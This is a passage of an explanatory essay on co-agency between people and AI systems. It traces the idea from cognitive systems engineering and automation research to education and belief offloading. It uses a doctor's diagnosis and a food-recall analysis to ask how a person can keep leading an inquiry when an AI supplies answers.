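# Co-agency in human–AI systems: how people can keep the lead in reasoning when an AI supplies the answers

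## What co-agency means and where the idea comes from

Co-agency is the idea that a person and a machine working towards a goal form one system, which designers should build and judge by what the two achieve together. The term comes from cognitive systems engineering, a field that developed in the early 1980s to study people who run complicated machinery. Researchers have since used it in aviation, driver assistance, robot safety and education, and its meaning has shifted. The idea matters more now because AI models interpret the evidence and give reasons and a conclusion, which operators used to do for themselves.

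Suppose a hospital doctor has a patient whose blood sodium has been falling for three days. She types the lab results and drug list into an AI model and asks for the cause. A minute later, she has an answer that identifies a diuretic the patient started last month as the most likely cause, gives reasons why two other causes are less likely, and recommends stopping the drug today. She follows the argument line by line, finds nothing wrong with it, and signs the order to stop the drug.

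The conclusion may well be right, but the AI's output determined which results counted, which alternatives were worth mentioning and how sure to be, while the doctor only typed and agreed. If a colleague asks her next week why she ruled out the other causes, she can only point to the page. Did she lead the inquiry or only sign off on it? If she only signed off, what would she and the model have to do differently?

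### From interaction to co-agency

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, the founders of cognitive systems engineering, began working together in 1979 and set out their theory most fully in the two-volume *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005 and 2006). Bade (2008), in *Cognitive systems*, a review of both volumes for librarians, quotes their basic definition of a cognitive system as one that "can modify its behaviour on the basis of experience" so as to reach what Hollnagel and Woods call anti-entropic ends. That is, it learns enough to keep a process in order despite disturbances. The definition doesn't mention a mind, so it covers not only a pilot but also the pilot and autopilot together, or the airline that runs them both. When people and machines control a process together, Hollnagel and Woods call the whole a joint cognitive system, and they say its defining feature is co-agency rather than interaction.

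The objection to "interaction" is that the word assumes two finished things with a channel between them. A designer who thinks this way builds the machine, takes the person as given and then works on the screen that connects them. This picture rested on the psychology of the time, which modelled a person as something that receives information, processes it and responds. Hollnagel and Woods thought this model was wrong, because operators look for information and choose what to look at according to what they are trying to do. What a pilot knows at a given moment therefore depends jointly on the pilot's aim, the situation and the information the machine makes available. An analyst who studies the pilot and the autopilot separately will miss what made the flight go well or badly.

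They also had practical reasons. Technical systems were growing more complex, and clumsy uses of new technology were causing failures of their own. They did not think more information would solve these problems, and called the belief that more data automatically leads to better decisions one of "the most unfortunate mistakes of the information society". *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) gives the shortest description of the alternative, in which human and machine are "considered together, rather than as separate entities".

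The new unit changes what counts as success. An autopilot can have a superb record on its own and still be part of a bad system if the crew can't tell what it is doing. Woods also drew a rule from this change of unit, which he called the first law of cooperative systems: if one party does everything, that is no longer cooperation. The doctor's case comes close to breaking this rule.

Bade reports that Hollnagel and Woods, in the 2005 volume, observe that in practice the purpose of a joint system is often the purpose of its human part. This describes how such systems tend to be, but leaves open who should prevail when the person and the machine reach different conclusions.

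### Machines that amplify and machines that interpret

Hollnagel and Woods took their view of what machines should do for people from the philosopher Don Ihde, who distinguished two ways an instrument can mediate between a person and the world.

In an *embodiment relation*, the instrument extends the body and amplifies what its user can do. For example, a doctor listens to the heart through a stethoscope. Hollnagel and Woods explain the benefit with requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics, the study of control. Under this principle, a controller needs at least as many different responses as the process has ways of going wrong. An amplifying machine adds its own variety to the operator's, so the pair can handle more than the operator could alone.

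In a *hermeneutic relation*, the instrument interprets the world for the user and displays the result. If a monitor showing only the word "stable" replaced the stethoscope, the doctor would attend to the monitor instead of the heart. According to Hollnagel and Woods, the machine in such a relation takes over all communication between operator and process, and the operator's understanding may shrink to "representation-dependent shallow knowledge", meaning knowledge of how the display looks. They expected this problem to grow as computers became more sophisticated, because people would be more likely to use them as interpreters. They made it their field's job to promote amplification instead.

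An AI that supplies finished answers falls on the interpreting side, and Woods had analyzed this case twenty years before the book appeared. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, imagined a "computer consultant" of the kind that AI companies were then starting to sell, an expert system that reached its conclusions by formal rules. The user starts the session, but the machine controls which data the user must provide, and then it offers a solution. The user may ask for an explanation, which usually just justifies that solution, before accepting or overriding the solution.

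Woods criticized the joint system this creates because it leaves the person with two jobs, fetching data for the machine and catching its bad answers. The designers had in effect made the person the machine's interface with the world. They also treated a user's reluctance to accept the output as a defect in the user and looked for ways to overcome it. For example, Woods cites a proposal for a medical system to let physicians enter the facts they considered important, even if the program made no use of them.

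Woods also saw a problem in the last step. The physician is responsible for what happens to the patient and formally has the authority to overrule the machine, but in practice she can only accept or reject its answer. Woods expected some people in that position to reject everything and find reasons to call the machine unreliable, and others to stop overruling it because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. He called this the responsibility/authority double-bind. Calling in a human specialist usually avoids it, since the specialist takes over both the authority and the responsibility.

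Catching bad answers is also harder than it sounds. Woods quotes a description of integrated-circuit designers whose layout program finished the job except for five wires. The engineer who had to place those five did not know why the program had put the rest where it did, and so had to think through the entire problem again. Woods wrote that almost nobody knew how well people in general could tell a machine's good solutions from its bad ones.

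His alternative was to treat the machine's output as evidence. With Robert Sorkin he had modelled a joint system as two decision makers in a row. An automated monitor raises an alert, and a person checks it against other data and decides. The pair could do much better or much worse than the monitor alone, depending mainly on how readily the monitor raised alerts, the person's workload and the person's strategy for checking. The alert was most useful as evidence to weigh, but it quickly lost that value when the monitor was biased towards or against reporting an event, however sensitive its detector.

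Human advisers can have the same fault as machines. Woods cites studies by Alty and Coombs of people seeking advice from human experts. In the unsatisfactory encounters, the adviser controlled the conversation, asked for particular facts, considered them and gave a solution with little explanation of how they had reached it.

Woods's critique of 1985 expert systems applies only in part to an AI model in 2026. He was analysing a hypothetical design, and he offered arguments more than measurements. The doctor can also now answer back. She can ask for the best case against the diuretic or for the test result that would overturn the diagnosis, or she can tell the model to withhold its conclusion until she has formed her own. Hollnagel and Woods complained that menus and icons make people behave like automata, since the designer has chosen the options in advance, and open conversation removes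 much of the basis for that complaint. The same model can therefore amplify or interpret, depending on what the person asks of it and what the design encourages. But where the exchange ends with a finished answer and a decision to accept it, the doctor is in the same position as she was with the consultant Woods criticised.

### Who is in command: cockpits, cars and robots

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese systems engineer, applied the idea to aircraft and cars. By human–machine coagency (he drops the hyphen) he means humans and smart machines cooperating in a way that adapts to the situation. He draws on accidents to reach a conclusion that many advocates of human control would resist.

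In one of them, in 1985, a Boeing 747 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet near San Francisco when its rightmost engine failed. The uneven thrust began to swing the nose sideways. The rudder would normally correct this, but the autopilot could not use it at the time, so it held the aircraft by lowering the left wing. The crew, meanwhile, were watching the airspeed drop and trying unsuccessfully to bring it back up. The captain then disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand. That removed the correction that had been holding the aircraft, and it rolled to the right, nosed over and dived. The captain regained control at 9,500 feet.

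According to Inagaki, the automation was strong enough to mask the trouble and gave the pilots no explicit sign of how hard it was working. The captain had full authority the whole time, and the override worked as designed, but he lacked the knowledge to predict what using it would do. The doctor's right to reject the page has the same weakness if the page is all she knows about the case.

A more everyday example from Inagaki is even closer to the situation of someone reading an AI's answer. A driver waits to pull out at a junction where a building blocks the view. The driver's car receives a radio signal from another vehicle and warns that a car is coming from the right. The driver cannot see the other car or check the warning, and so can only believe it or ignore it. A driver who has had false alarms before may well ignore it.

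But Inagaki does not always argue for keeping the human in charge. An analysis of 359 head-on and rear-end collisions in Japan between 1993 and 2001 found that 37.9 per cent of the drivers had neither braked nor steered. A warning is little use to a driver who will not react in time, so Inagaki concludes that the car should sometimes brake without the driver deciding to.

Inagaki made the case mathematically for aircraft. If an engine fails during take-off, the crew should stop if the aircraft is below a decision speed, called V1, and continue if it has reached that speed. He compared the expected loss when an automated system decides with the expected loss when a pilot does, allowing for false alarms and for pilots who hesitate. If the alert comes well below V1, the pilot should decide, even allowing for slips and delays. If it comes so close to V1 that neither pilot nor machine can begin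 to stop in time, the automation should decide. In between, either may be the better choice. He also found that, in the mathematical analysis, a display that tells the pilot to go or to abort removes the machine's advantage close to V1. In a flight simulator, the display did not fully remove that advantage. Some overrun accidents still occurred when pilots kept full authority, but none occurred when the computer could take over.

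Inagaki concludes from this that designers should not assume the human must always be in command, and that authority should pass back and forth as circumstances require. He also suggests dropping the phrase "human-centred" because it sets up a contest between people and machines. Hollnagel and Woods had themselves called it "an attractive but ill-defined concept".

It is a good argument, and it relies heavily on time pressure. A pilot who gets a collision warning has about five seconds to respond, and a driver may have less. A doctor usually has hours, and a historian or policy analyst may have months. Most inquiries do not need a response within seconds, so the strongest reason for letting the machine take command mostly does not apply to them. Another reason, that the machine's judgment is better, does not depend on speed and could apply to them.

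Engineers have since applied co-agency to factories and warehouses. In *Interdependence Analysis in collaborative robot applications from a joint cognitive functional perspective*, Adriaensen, Berx and colleagues (2022) study robots that work alongside people. They analyse co-agency itself, asking what the worker and the robot must do for each other to keep their goals coordinated, whereas safety analysis normally starts from an undesirable outcome, such as a crushed hand. Their five-step method combines interdependence analysis with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which maps the functions in a piece of work and traces how variation in one affects the others. They study situation awareness, the grasp of what is going on, through exchanges that an observer can watch rather than as something in the operator's head. They demonstrate the method on a hypothetical warehouse, which shows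 that an analyst can carry it out but not whether it prevents injuries. A later chapter, *The FRAM-IA to Understand and Assess Distributed Cognition and Control*, applies the method to cases where a pilot takes over from an unsafe autopilot or an operator presses a robot's emergency stop.

Other engineers have kept the joint system but put the human back in charge. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) builds on Hollnagel and Woods and describes a human–AI team as two "cognitive agents" that collaborate, with the human as leader and holder of ultimate authority. It bases this on a commitment to human-centred AI, the view that such systems exist to augment people. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) also keeps the human as leader. The tension in this position is easy to see in *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a Chinese review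 that treats human and AI as partners of equal cognitive standing but reserves the final decision for the human. The two claims are compatible, because standing concerns what each party can contribute, while authority concerns who answers for the result. But equal standing is then no reason for the human to lead, so human leadership needs a separate argument.

### Co-agency in education and among academics

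In education, the term co-agency first described relationships between people, with no AI involved. *Learning Compass 2030*, a vision for education that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2019, depicts a student using a compass to find a way through unfamiliar ground, rather than being given directions as in older schooling. The OECD uses co-agency to mean the way peers, teachers, families and communities interact with the student and guide them towards well-being. It adds that student agency does not mean autonomy or free choice.

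In the educational version of co-agency, unlike the engineering one, the person is supposed to become more capable over time. A good teacher's guidance should leave the student better able to take the lead. People don't judge an autopilot by whether the pilot flies better after using it, though perhaps they should.

Educational researchers have been slow to apply the OECD's idea of co-agency to AI. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026) reviewed studies of AI literacy for teachers and found that most reduce agency to a willingness to adopt AI tools, skill in writing prompts or the freedom to decide when to use a tool. It found no systematic extension of the OECD's idea to relations between people and AI. One attempt is *Strengthening Human Epistemic Agency in the Symbiotic Learning Partnership* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which explores an epistemic agency (the capacity to form, check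 and answer for beliefs) shared by humans and generative AI.

*Learning with machines* (2026) goes furthest and proposes a theory of *epistemic co-agency*, a stance in which learners challenge the assumptions in AI output, bring out its contradictions and assert what the paper calls "epistemic sovereignty". It criticises older theories of learning for assuming that only humans reason. On this view, a good education produces people who can reason both with generative systems and against them.

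Hollnagel and Woods treated co-agency as a property of the system and held designers responsible for it. *Learning with machines* treats it as a property of the learner and makes teachers responsible. In the doctor's case, the first approach would be to redesign the exchange so that she no longer starts with a complete answer. The second would be to train her to challenge the answer, though training alone asks a lot of someone who is tired at the end of a shift.

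*Reclaiming Epistemic Agency* (2026) tries to combine shared agency with human accountability. In its *relational* co-agency, competence and judgement arise from the relations among student, tool and setting, and everyone must be able to see who decided which tasks go to the AI and which to the student. It adds an *ethical* co-agency, in which human and AI share responsibility for the outcome but the human keeps primary responsibility and accountability. In practice, the human then acts as a monitor. This role is close to the filtering job that Woods thought people were poorly placed to do, and making them accountable does not make it easier.

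While the work above concerns what co-agency ought to be, Yang and Ma (2025), in *Classifying Epistemic Relationships in Human-AI Interaction*, interviewed 31 researchers across disciplines about what they actually do with AI in their research and teaching. They coded each account for how the person assessed the AI, what kind of trust was involved, what standing the person kept as a knower, and which activities and metaphors the person mentioned. They identified five types of relationship: epistemic abstention, instrumental reliance, contingent delegation, co-agency collaboration and authority displacement. As the labels suggest, these range from keeping AI out of one's knowledge work, to using it as a tool, handing it tasks under conditions, working things out with it, and letting it take the expert's place.

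In this scheme, co-agency is one of several relationships and is close to the loss of authority. The published version, Yang and Ma's *Towards a typology of epistemic relationships in human–AI interaction* (2026), stresses that the relationships depend on the practice at hand, and *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises the finding as variation by task, domain and expertise. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask whether a person "has" co-agency with AI without knowing what the person is doing. The evidence comes from interviews, so it records how academics describe their habits, and a scholar who reports a lively collaboration may be deferring to the AI more than they realise.

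### What the definitions say about authority

| Use of the term | Who or what acts together | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Hollnagel and Woods | People and machines that control a process | No fixed holder, though the purpose is often the person's |
| Inagaki | Pilot or driver and automation | Passes between them with the situation |
| Adriaensen and colleagues | Worker and robot | Control is shared, and the analysis maps how |
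| *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* | Human and AI as a team | The human, as leader |
| OECD | Student, peers, teachers, family and community | The student steers and the others guide |
| *Learning with machines* | Learner and generative AI | The learner, who must assert it |
| *Reclaiming Epistemic Agency* | Student and AI in a learning setting | Joint responsibility, with the human primarily accountable |
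| Yang and Ma | Academic and AI | Differs between the five relationships |

The answers in the last column differ, and the oldest entries put the least weight on human leadership. Suppose the doctor agrees with the AI every time and her patients do better than anyone else's. Judged only on joint performance, hers is an excellent system. We can fault it only if we think the person should also stay in charge of the inquiry, from its question to its conclusion. Co-agency in the engineers' sense doesn't include that requirement, so someone has to add it and defend it. *From Fear to Framework*, which describes a 2026 relational framework, at least splits authority into parts that can be debated separately: initiative, decision scope, oversight and responsibility.

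Much of the relevant research never uses the word "co-agency". Researchers more often write about human–machine teaming, and they disagree about what to call things. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) describes a dispute between those who call an AI a tool and those who call it a teammate. A third group would drop both labels and prefers "joint cognitive activity". In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025) define a team as at least one human and one machine working towards a shared goal. They count interaction as teamwork once the activities and outcomes of the two depend on each other and the machine can act independently and on its own initiative.

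Woods himself switched between these vocabularies. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) say that a machine that cooperates with people must let them see what it is doing and what it will do next, and let them redirect it easily when they see a need. The autopilot over San Francisco hardly met the first condition, and it met the second only in the crudest way, by letting the pilots disconnect it.

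## What a person must keep in order to lead an inquiry

People can redirect a machine well only if they know where the work ought to go. Christoffersen and Woods set out what the machine must allow, but not what the person must contribute. We could call the person who makes that contribution to an inquiry its epistemic leader ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge), though that term has no settled definition. The nearest established idea is epistemic agency, and *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) notes that its meaning and scope are also still under debate.

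The same paper contrasts "a human-led inquiry", in which AI is a tool or collaborator, with AI agents that pursue knowledge without sustained human input. The doctor with the sodium case falls between the two. She typed the question and signed the order, but the AI did most of the inquiry in the minute between those steps.

### Five things to keep

A workable definition is that a person leads an inquiry when she sets its question, sets the standard of evidence, weighs the evidence, endorses the conclusion for reasons she can give, and can reopen it. Each part has support in the literature, though no single source includes all five.

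The question comes first because it determines where everyone looks. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, a framework for executives, asks who does each part of the leading in a decision: framing the problem, coming up with options, challenging them, changing course or deciding, and answering for the result. The doctor asked for the cause of the low sodium. Her patient had been taking the diuretic for a month, but the sodium had been falling for only three days. If she had asked what changed three days ago, the search might have turned to the drip the nurses started that morning.

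The standard of evidence covers how much evidence is enough to act on and what would count against a favoured answer. *Agentivism* (Yan and Gašević, 2026), a theory of learning with AI, makes the learner responsible for setting criteria and deciding what counts as acceptable reasoning or evidence. The doctor might decide not to blame the diuretic until she has a urine result, because very dilute urine would count against it.

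Weighing is harder to observe, and easy to confuse with careful reading. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe human judgement as a loop in which people check claims against evidence, run into counterexamples and revise. They call it "Epistemia" when plausible language replaces that checking, so that the user only accepts or rejects a finished answer. By reading line by line, the doctor could tell that the argument was coherent, but not what evidence it had left out.

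The sources differ on how much endorsement requires. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines epistemic agency as the capacity to form, revise and endorse beliefs for reasons one recognises as one's own. The philosopher Catherine Elgin asks for more, according to *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking. On her account, a person must be the causal source of her own epistemic acts, and a system that hands her a verified conclusion has replaced her agency even if the conclusion is right. Taken literally, this would rule out most expert work. A doctor who relies on a sodium test does not run it herself, yet nobody thinks the laboratory has taken over her judgement. It is enough for her to endorse the conclusion herself, even if others carried out some of the steps behind it.

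Finally, she has to be able to revisit earlier steps in her reasoning. If the sodium is still falling two days after she stops the drug, she should know which step to doubt first. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) proposes a lasting record for scientific work, called the Research State. It holds the questions, evidence, objections and decisions. Participants accept, reject or defer each contribution with a written reason, so anyone can later reconstruct why the work went the way it did. Such a record makes it much easier to revisit a step, but an AI model can also fill it in, so a complete record doesn't show that the person had reasons of her own.

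The definition leaves out one item on Jadad's list, generating the options. A person can delegate this and still lead, though at some risk. Zheng and colleagues point out that whoever controls which hypotheses and alternatives appear can shape a decision without any right to approve it. The doctor needs at least to be able to ask for a cause that is not listed.

### Delegating the research and offloading the belief

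Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt make the most important distinction here, between *belief delegation* and *belief offloading*. In delegation, a person hands over research or analysis but keeps the final say on what to believe, an attitude they illustrate with "research this; I'll decide". In offloading, the belief's content, its justification or the rule for revising it moves to the AI system. Someone offloads a belief if she holds it mainly because the AI system endorsed it, or continues to hold it because the system keeps affirming it.

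They give three conditions for offloading. First, the person's belief must depend on the output, meaning that the output's framing, synthesis or recommendation helped cause it. Second, she must reason from the belief or act on it. Third, her later thinking must stay in line with the original output. The doctor meets the first condition when she blames the diuretic because of what she read on the page, and the second when she stops the drug. She meets the third if she still blames diuretics next month because of that page.

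The paper's formal definition requires all three conditions, but its discussion allows that offloading may already have occurred once the person depends on the output and acts on it. Persistence then marks the point where the belief becomes stable. The looser reading is more useful because a test that requires persistence would come too late for this patient.

Offloading and delegation both involve depending on the AI, but they differ in the person's grounds for endorsing the conclusion. Even a doctor who asks for the evidence on both sides and then makes up her own mind depends on how the output framed that evidence. One way to probe her grounds is to ask whether she would still believe the conclusion if the model had laid out the same evidence but withheld the verdict.

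Guingrich and colleagues illustrate the difference with groceries. A newcomer to Cambridge asks an AI model where to shop, gets the answer Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, and keeps going there. Over time, other people and even the newcomer come to see the newcomer as part of a "posh" group, although the newcomer would have chosen the cheaper Aldi based on their own values. In the contrasting case, the newcomer asks for a nearby shop with good prices and good quality. The AI compares the two supermarkets, and the newcomer picks Aldi. The paper's point is that the second shopper kept the decision. But the two cases already differed in the question, because the second shopper stated criteria and could judge the answer by them.

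Offloading has several modes, which can overlap. It is *intentional* when the doctor asks for a verdict and adopts it, and *unintentional* when the order of a list influences her without her noticing. In *automated* offloading she accepts a settled conclusion without questioning it, while in *assisted* offloading she queries and refines the output before adopting the belief. Because assisted offloading is still offloading, a long exchange with the model gives her more chances to object but doesn't guarantee that she is leading. A belief is *basic* if it came directly from the output and *non-basic* if it rests on something she offloaded earlier, as when she adopts the model's advice about which journals to trust and then believes what they print. The effects are *local* if they end with this diagnosis, and *network-level* if they change how she thinks about related cases.

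The paper proposes an *epistemic risk threshold* that separates harmless offloading from offloading with real consequences for what a person believes and does. It argues that people reach this threshold sooner with beliefs than with ordinary cognitive offloading, such as saving a password on a computer, because a belief guides action and influences other beliefs. In its examples, the risk is low or moderate for a shopping choice and high for political and religious views. However, the threshold is a line on a theoretical diagram without units, and the paper offers no data on where it lies.

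Yan and Gašević put the turning point earlier, in how the person divides the task. They argue that delegation can preserve learning while the learner still frames the problem, sets the criteria and decides what counts as good evidence. It undermines learning when the AI system takes over those jobs without anyone noticing, leaving the learner "mainly a selector or acceptor of fluent outputs". Someone who chooses between three drafts without criteria of her own is likely to pick the one that reads best, even though choosing feels like judgement.

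Yan and Gašević also argue that, after delegating, learners must check the output, rework it into something they can explain, and later perform with less support. The last requirement is a test of learning rather than of leading, because the doctor could lead this inquiry perfectly well and be no better at the next one. The theory is not yet established, and Yan and Gašević offer it as a source of testable propositions. One is that people will learn more when AI support leaves framing, criteria and justification to them than when it gives direct answers.

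### Signs that a person has the lead, or has lost it

The person's own impression is a poor guide. Guingrich and colleagues note that someone can depend on an AI's output and still feel that she decided for herself. Nor does it help much to look at how busy she is: Yan and Gašević cite research suggesting that students who see the AI as having more authority may write more about the content while taking less initiative. Better evidence lies in the trail she leaves, such as the sequence of prompts, the checks against sources and the quality of her explanations. A colleague with access to the doctor's chat and notes could look for these signs:

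| What she keeps | A sign that she has it | A sign that it is gone |
|---|---|---|
| The question | She changes it from "what is the cause?" to "what changed three days ago?" | Her only prompt asks for the cause, and her notes take over the output's account of the problem |
| The standard of evidence | She writes down which urine result would count against the diuretic before she sees it | She cannot name any result that would change her mind |
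| The weighing | She notes that the drug's start date fits badly and says how much that matters | Her notes repeat the output's ranking of causes and its level of confidence |
| The endorsement | With the page closed, she explains why she ruled out the other causes | She reads the reasons from the page, or says that the AI sounded sure |
| The power to reopen | When the sodium keeps falling, she returns to a cause she had set aside and says why | She asks the model whether it is still confident and leaves it there |

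None of these is conclusive, because an experienced doctor may do much of this in her head and a tired one may write nothing down. A gap in the notes is a reason to ask the doctor, and her answer will usually clear up more than the notes would.

### Can there be a leader in a joint system?

If the doctor and the model are co-agents in one system, and either one's contribution can change the outcome, it isn't obvious why one of them should lead.

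Advocates of human-centred AI, including Xu (2026) in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, want to keep both words. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue the case more fully in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*. They write that equal roles undermine human agency and can make people less engaged. AI also lacks the intentions and ethical judgement that leadership involves, so they prefer to say that it shares responsibilities. In their account, leadership shifts with the context, and the human does not have to make every decision. For example, an autonomous car handles routine driving while the person retains the authority to override it.

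The part of this argument that relies on what AI lacks may weaken as models improve, but the doctor's need to answer for the outcome should last longer. If the patient's family want to know what went wrong, they will ask her, and she can't honestly explain an inquiry she did not follow.

But Gao and colleagues' framework has a gap, because the human controls the AI's actions while the AI influences the human mainly through her mental model, the picture of the situation from which she reasons. That may be tolerable for a car, since what matters in the end is what the car does, but the purpose of an inquiry is to produce that picture. The doctor could hold a veto throughout while the AI's output shaped everything she might base a veto on.

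Jadad places human–AI relationships on a spectrum from Pure Human to Pure AI. In the *Centaur* position, a human frames and directs the work with AI's help. In the *Minotaur* position, AI drives the work while humans supervise, handle exceptions or hold an override. *Co-equal* work lies between them and requires that each side can change the frame, alter what counts as evidence and affect the next step, and that each treats the other as more than a source of input. It does not require equal legal authority or final accountability, which will mostly stay with people.

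His example is a researcher who spends weeks exploring complex data with an advanced reasoning system. The system finds patterns she didn't expect, and she revises her view of which lines of inquiry are promising. When she rejects or reframes its proposals, it adjusts them. This way of working is attractive because someone who never lets a collaborator's findings change her question wastes most of what the collaborator can contribute.

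Suppose the doctor had read in the model's output, without having asked, that the dates fit badly and that she should look at the drip. She would do well to change her question, and she would still be leading if she changed it because she saw why the dates mattered. Leading doesn't require that every good idea start with the person. The conflict with co-equal work is over the standard of evidence. If the output changes what counts as evidence and she can't judge whether the change is sound, she is following. Jadad warns that co-equal work becomes lopsided once either party controls the framing or the rules of evidence, and that humans can keep titles and sign-offs long after authority has moved. His framework is conceptual, and he allows that research may find no consistent difference in performance between the positions.

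Shared work can also look more equal than it is. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model and a person each controlled one figure in a maze, and the pair won when either figure reached the target. On every turn the model chose whether to move its own figure or give the person the move, with or without a recommended direction. Four authors played 480 games with four models. The three models that could reliably solve the maze alone involved the person in 77.5 to 82.5 per cent of first moves when the person's route was shorter, and almost never otherwise.

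But whenever a model handed the turn to the person on a first move, it also recommended a direction. This may have been good teamwork in a small game, since the person was free to ignore the advice and saw only the area nearby, while the model could see the whole map. Still, the model was deciding who moved and proposing where to go, which is closer to Jadad's Minotaur, even though a count of the person's moves would have suggested an active partner.

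Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position: AI as Part of Self*, argue that AI now takes part in how people direct their attention and reason, so it is wrong to picture the person and the AI as rivals for the lead. Designers, they say, should treat AI as part of the person's own cognition and build the pair so that each constrains the other, which they call co-regulation.

Their best argument is that control from outside comes only after AI has shaped what a person thinks about. They borrow the idea of "System 0", an extra layer of thinking in which AI filters and arranges what a person sees before she starts to deliberate. A search engine used to show a list of competing sources, whereas an AI model searches, selects and combines them in one step. The user may feel that she understands because an explanation is always there, but she can no longer audit it, since she can't see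 how the evidence was chosen.

Gutoreva and colleagues answer the objection that better design could restore human supervision by arguing that supervision breaks down once the tool has altered the thinking a person uses to supervise. They also answer the objection that AI has no intentions of its own, arguing that its effects on people's thinking are the same either way. They acknowledge that no one has directly validated the framework, that System 0 remains a theoretical proposal, and that the close integration they describe may hold only with sustained use.

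Even if they are right, someone still has to give the reasons. If the AI is part of the doctor, the belief about the diuretic was in some sense hers all along, and the distinction between delegating and offloading seems to disappear. Guingrich and colleagues also accept that outside objects can become part of a person's mind, but they keep the distinction, because believing something means taking a stance that one must answer for. The colleague who wants to know about the other causes will ask the doctor. The timing argument is stronger than the claim about the self, and it gives her a practical reason to settle her question and her standard before she sees any output.

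### Final approval is too little, and doing every step is too much

Zheng and colleagues argue that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it. Otherwise approval risks becoming a formality, and the person may be blamed for an outcome she could not meaningfully control. They add that explanations and confidence scores do not make approval substantive by themselves. Many accounts of human oversight are less strict and would accept the doctor's signature because it was genuine and she could have withheld it. She had an explanation, but the only objections in front of her were the two causes that the page had already dismissed, and she asked for no checks.

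A person leading an inquiry doesn't have to do everything herself. Zheng and colleagues distinguish between an activity, the actor who performs it and the authority to act on the result, and they describe three AI systems for science in these terms. In the Virtual Lab, a human researcher sets the objective and can redirect the work through high-level feedback, while an AI "PI agent", named after a laboratory's principal investigator, runs discussions among other AI agents. In AutoResearchClaw, AI may work by itself until it reaches a checkpoint, where a human decides whether it continues. In Co-Scientist, AI agents generate and rank hypotheses, and a scientist picks which ones to test in experiments.

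A human holds real authority in all three, but may or may not lead the inquiry. A scientist who tests Co-Scientist's top hypothesis because it ranked first has relied on the ranking instead of weighing the hypotheses himself. Another scientist, who passes over that hypothesis because her own laboratory's earlier results count against it, leads the inquiry even though she does no more of the work than he does.

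A person can set the question or the standard for an inquiry without inventing it. A teacher may assign the question, and a hospital guideline may specify what evidence a doctor needs before she stops a drug. The doctor has made that standard her own if she can explain what it is for and when she would depart from it.

Some inquiries aren't worth leading. Zheng and colleagues suggest that simple assistance, or letting AI do most of the work, may suit tasks that are bounded, low in risk and easy to verify. We can't tell from a definition of leading whether a person should lead when the AI reasons better than she does.

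A person leading an inquiry does not need to weigh every piece of evidence, only the points that could change the conclusion. To recognise those points, she has to know something about the steps she hands over to the AI, and some steps require much more of this knowledge than others.

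## Dividing an inquiry between the person and the AI

The first design task is to decide which steps of an inquiry the person takes, which the AI takes, and what each needs from the other along the way. If nobody decides, an AI model that can do every step will do them all and give the person the answer.

Suppose an analyst at a food safety agency receives 31 reports of *Salmonella* infection from three regions within nine days, and has to decide whether they justify a food recall. He gives an AI model the reports and the patients' questionnaires. The model merges them, finds that 22 of the 31 patients ate the same brand of hummus, considers two other foods and recommends recalling the hummus. More people will fall ill if the hummus is contaminated and he waits, but recalling harmless hummus may ruin its producer while people go on eating whatever is making them ill.

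### Older rules for who does what

Engineers call this decision function allocation, and Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes three traditional rules for it.

*Comparison allocation* gives each function to whichever party does it better. Its best-known aid is a list, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951, of what people do better and what machines do better. Critics found the list too general and pointed out that using it properly requires data about the particular setting, which mostly don't exist. If an AI can do every step, the rule may also leave the analyst nothing to do, since the AI will read 31 questionnaires faster than he will and may well weigh the results better too. Comparing performance on each step separately ignores how people often do one step to prepare for the next, as when an analyst reads the questionnaires and learns things he would never have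 thought to ask about.

Under *leftover allocation*, machines do every task they can and people do the rest. This left people with most of the job when machines could do little, but now it may leave them with only a signature that the law requires.

Under *economic allocation*, a person keeps a function only if automating it would cost more than paying them to do it. An AI model can read a questionnaire for almost nothing. But a cost comparison can easily leave out what happens later if the analyst hasn't read the questionnaires. For example, the analyst may be unable to answer when the producer's lawyer asks about the nine patients who never mentioned hummus.

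Another approach divides the work by stage. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out a framework for deciding which of four stages to automate and how far: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. An airliner's collision-avoidance system, for example, detects the position and altitude of nearby aircraft, works out whether one is a threat and chooses whether to climb or descend, and the pilot flies the manoeuvre. By that standard the recall looks sensibly divided, because the AI gathers and analyses the information and proposes a decision, while the analyst decides and acts.

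But the scheme works best when gathering information is routine, and here it isn't. In one region, interviewers used a form with a tick box for that brand of hummus, and 14 of 15 patients ticked it. In the other two regions, they asked an open question about what patients had eaten, and 8 of 16 mentioned it. Merging those answers into one column headed "ate the hummus" counts as acquiring information, but it also determines a good part of the conclusion. An AI model may also go back for more records once it has identified a suspect food, so its analysis determines what information it acquires. An analyst who joins at the decision stage relies on these earlier choices without seeing them.

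Designers can use either the rules or the stages to fix a division in advance. Inagaki argues that they must also decide when each party does what, because people tire and conditions change. For cockpits and cars, he recommended the *trading of authority*, in which control passes back and forth and either party may start the exchange. One system for combat aircraft warns the pilot of a coming collision with the ground, takes over if the pilot does not pull up, and returns control once the terrain is clear.

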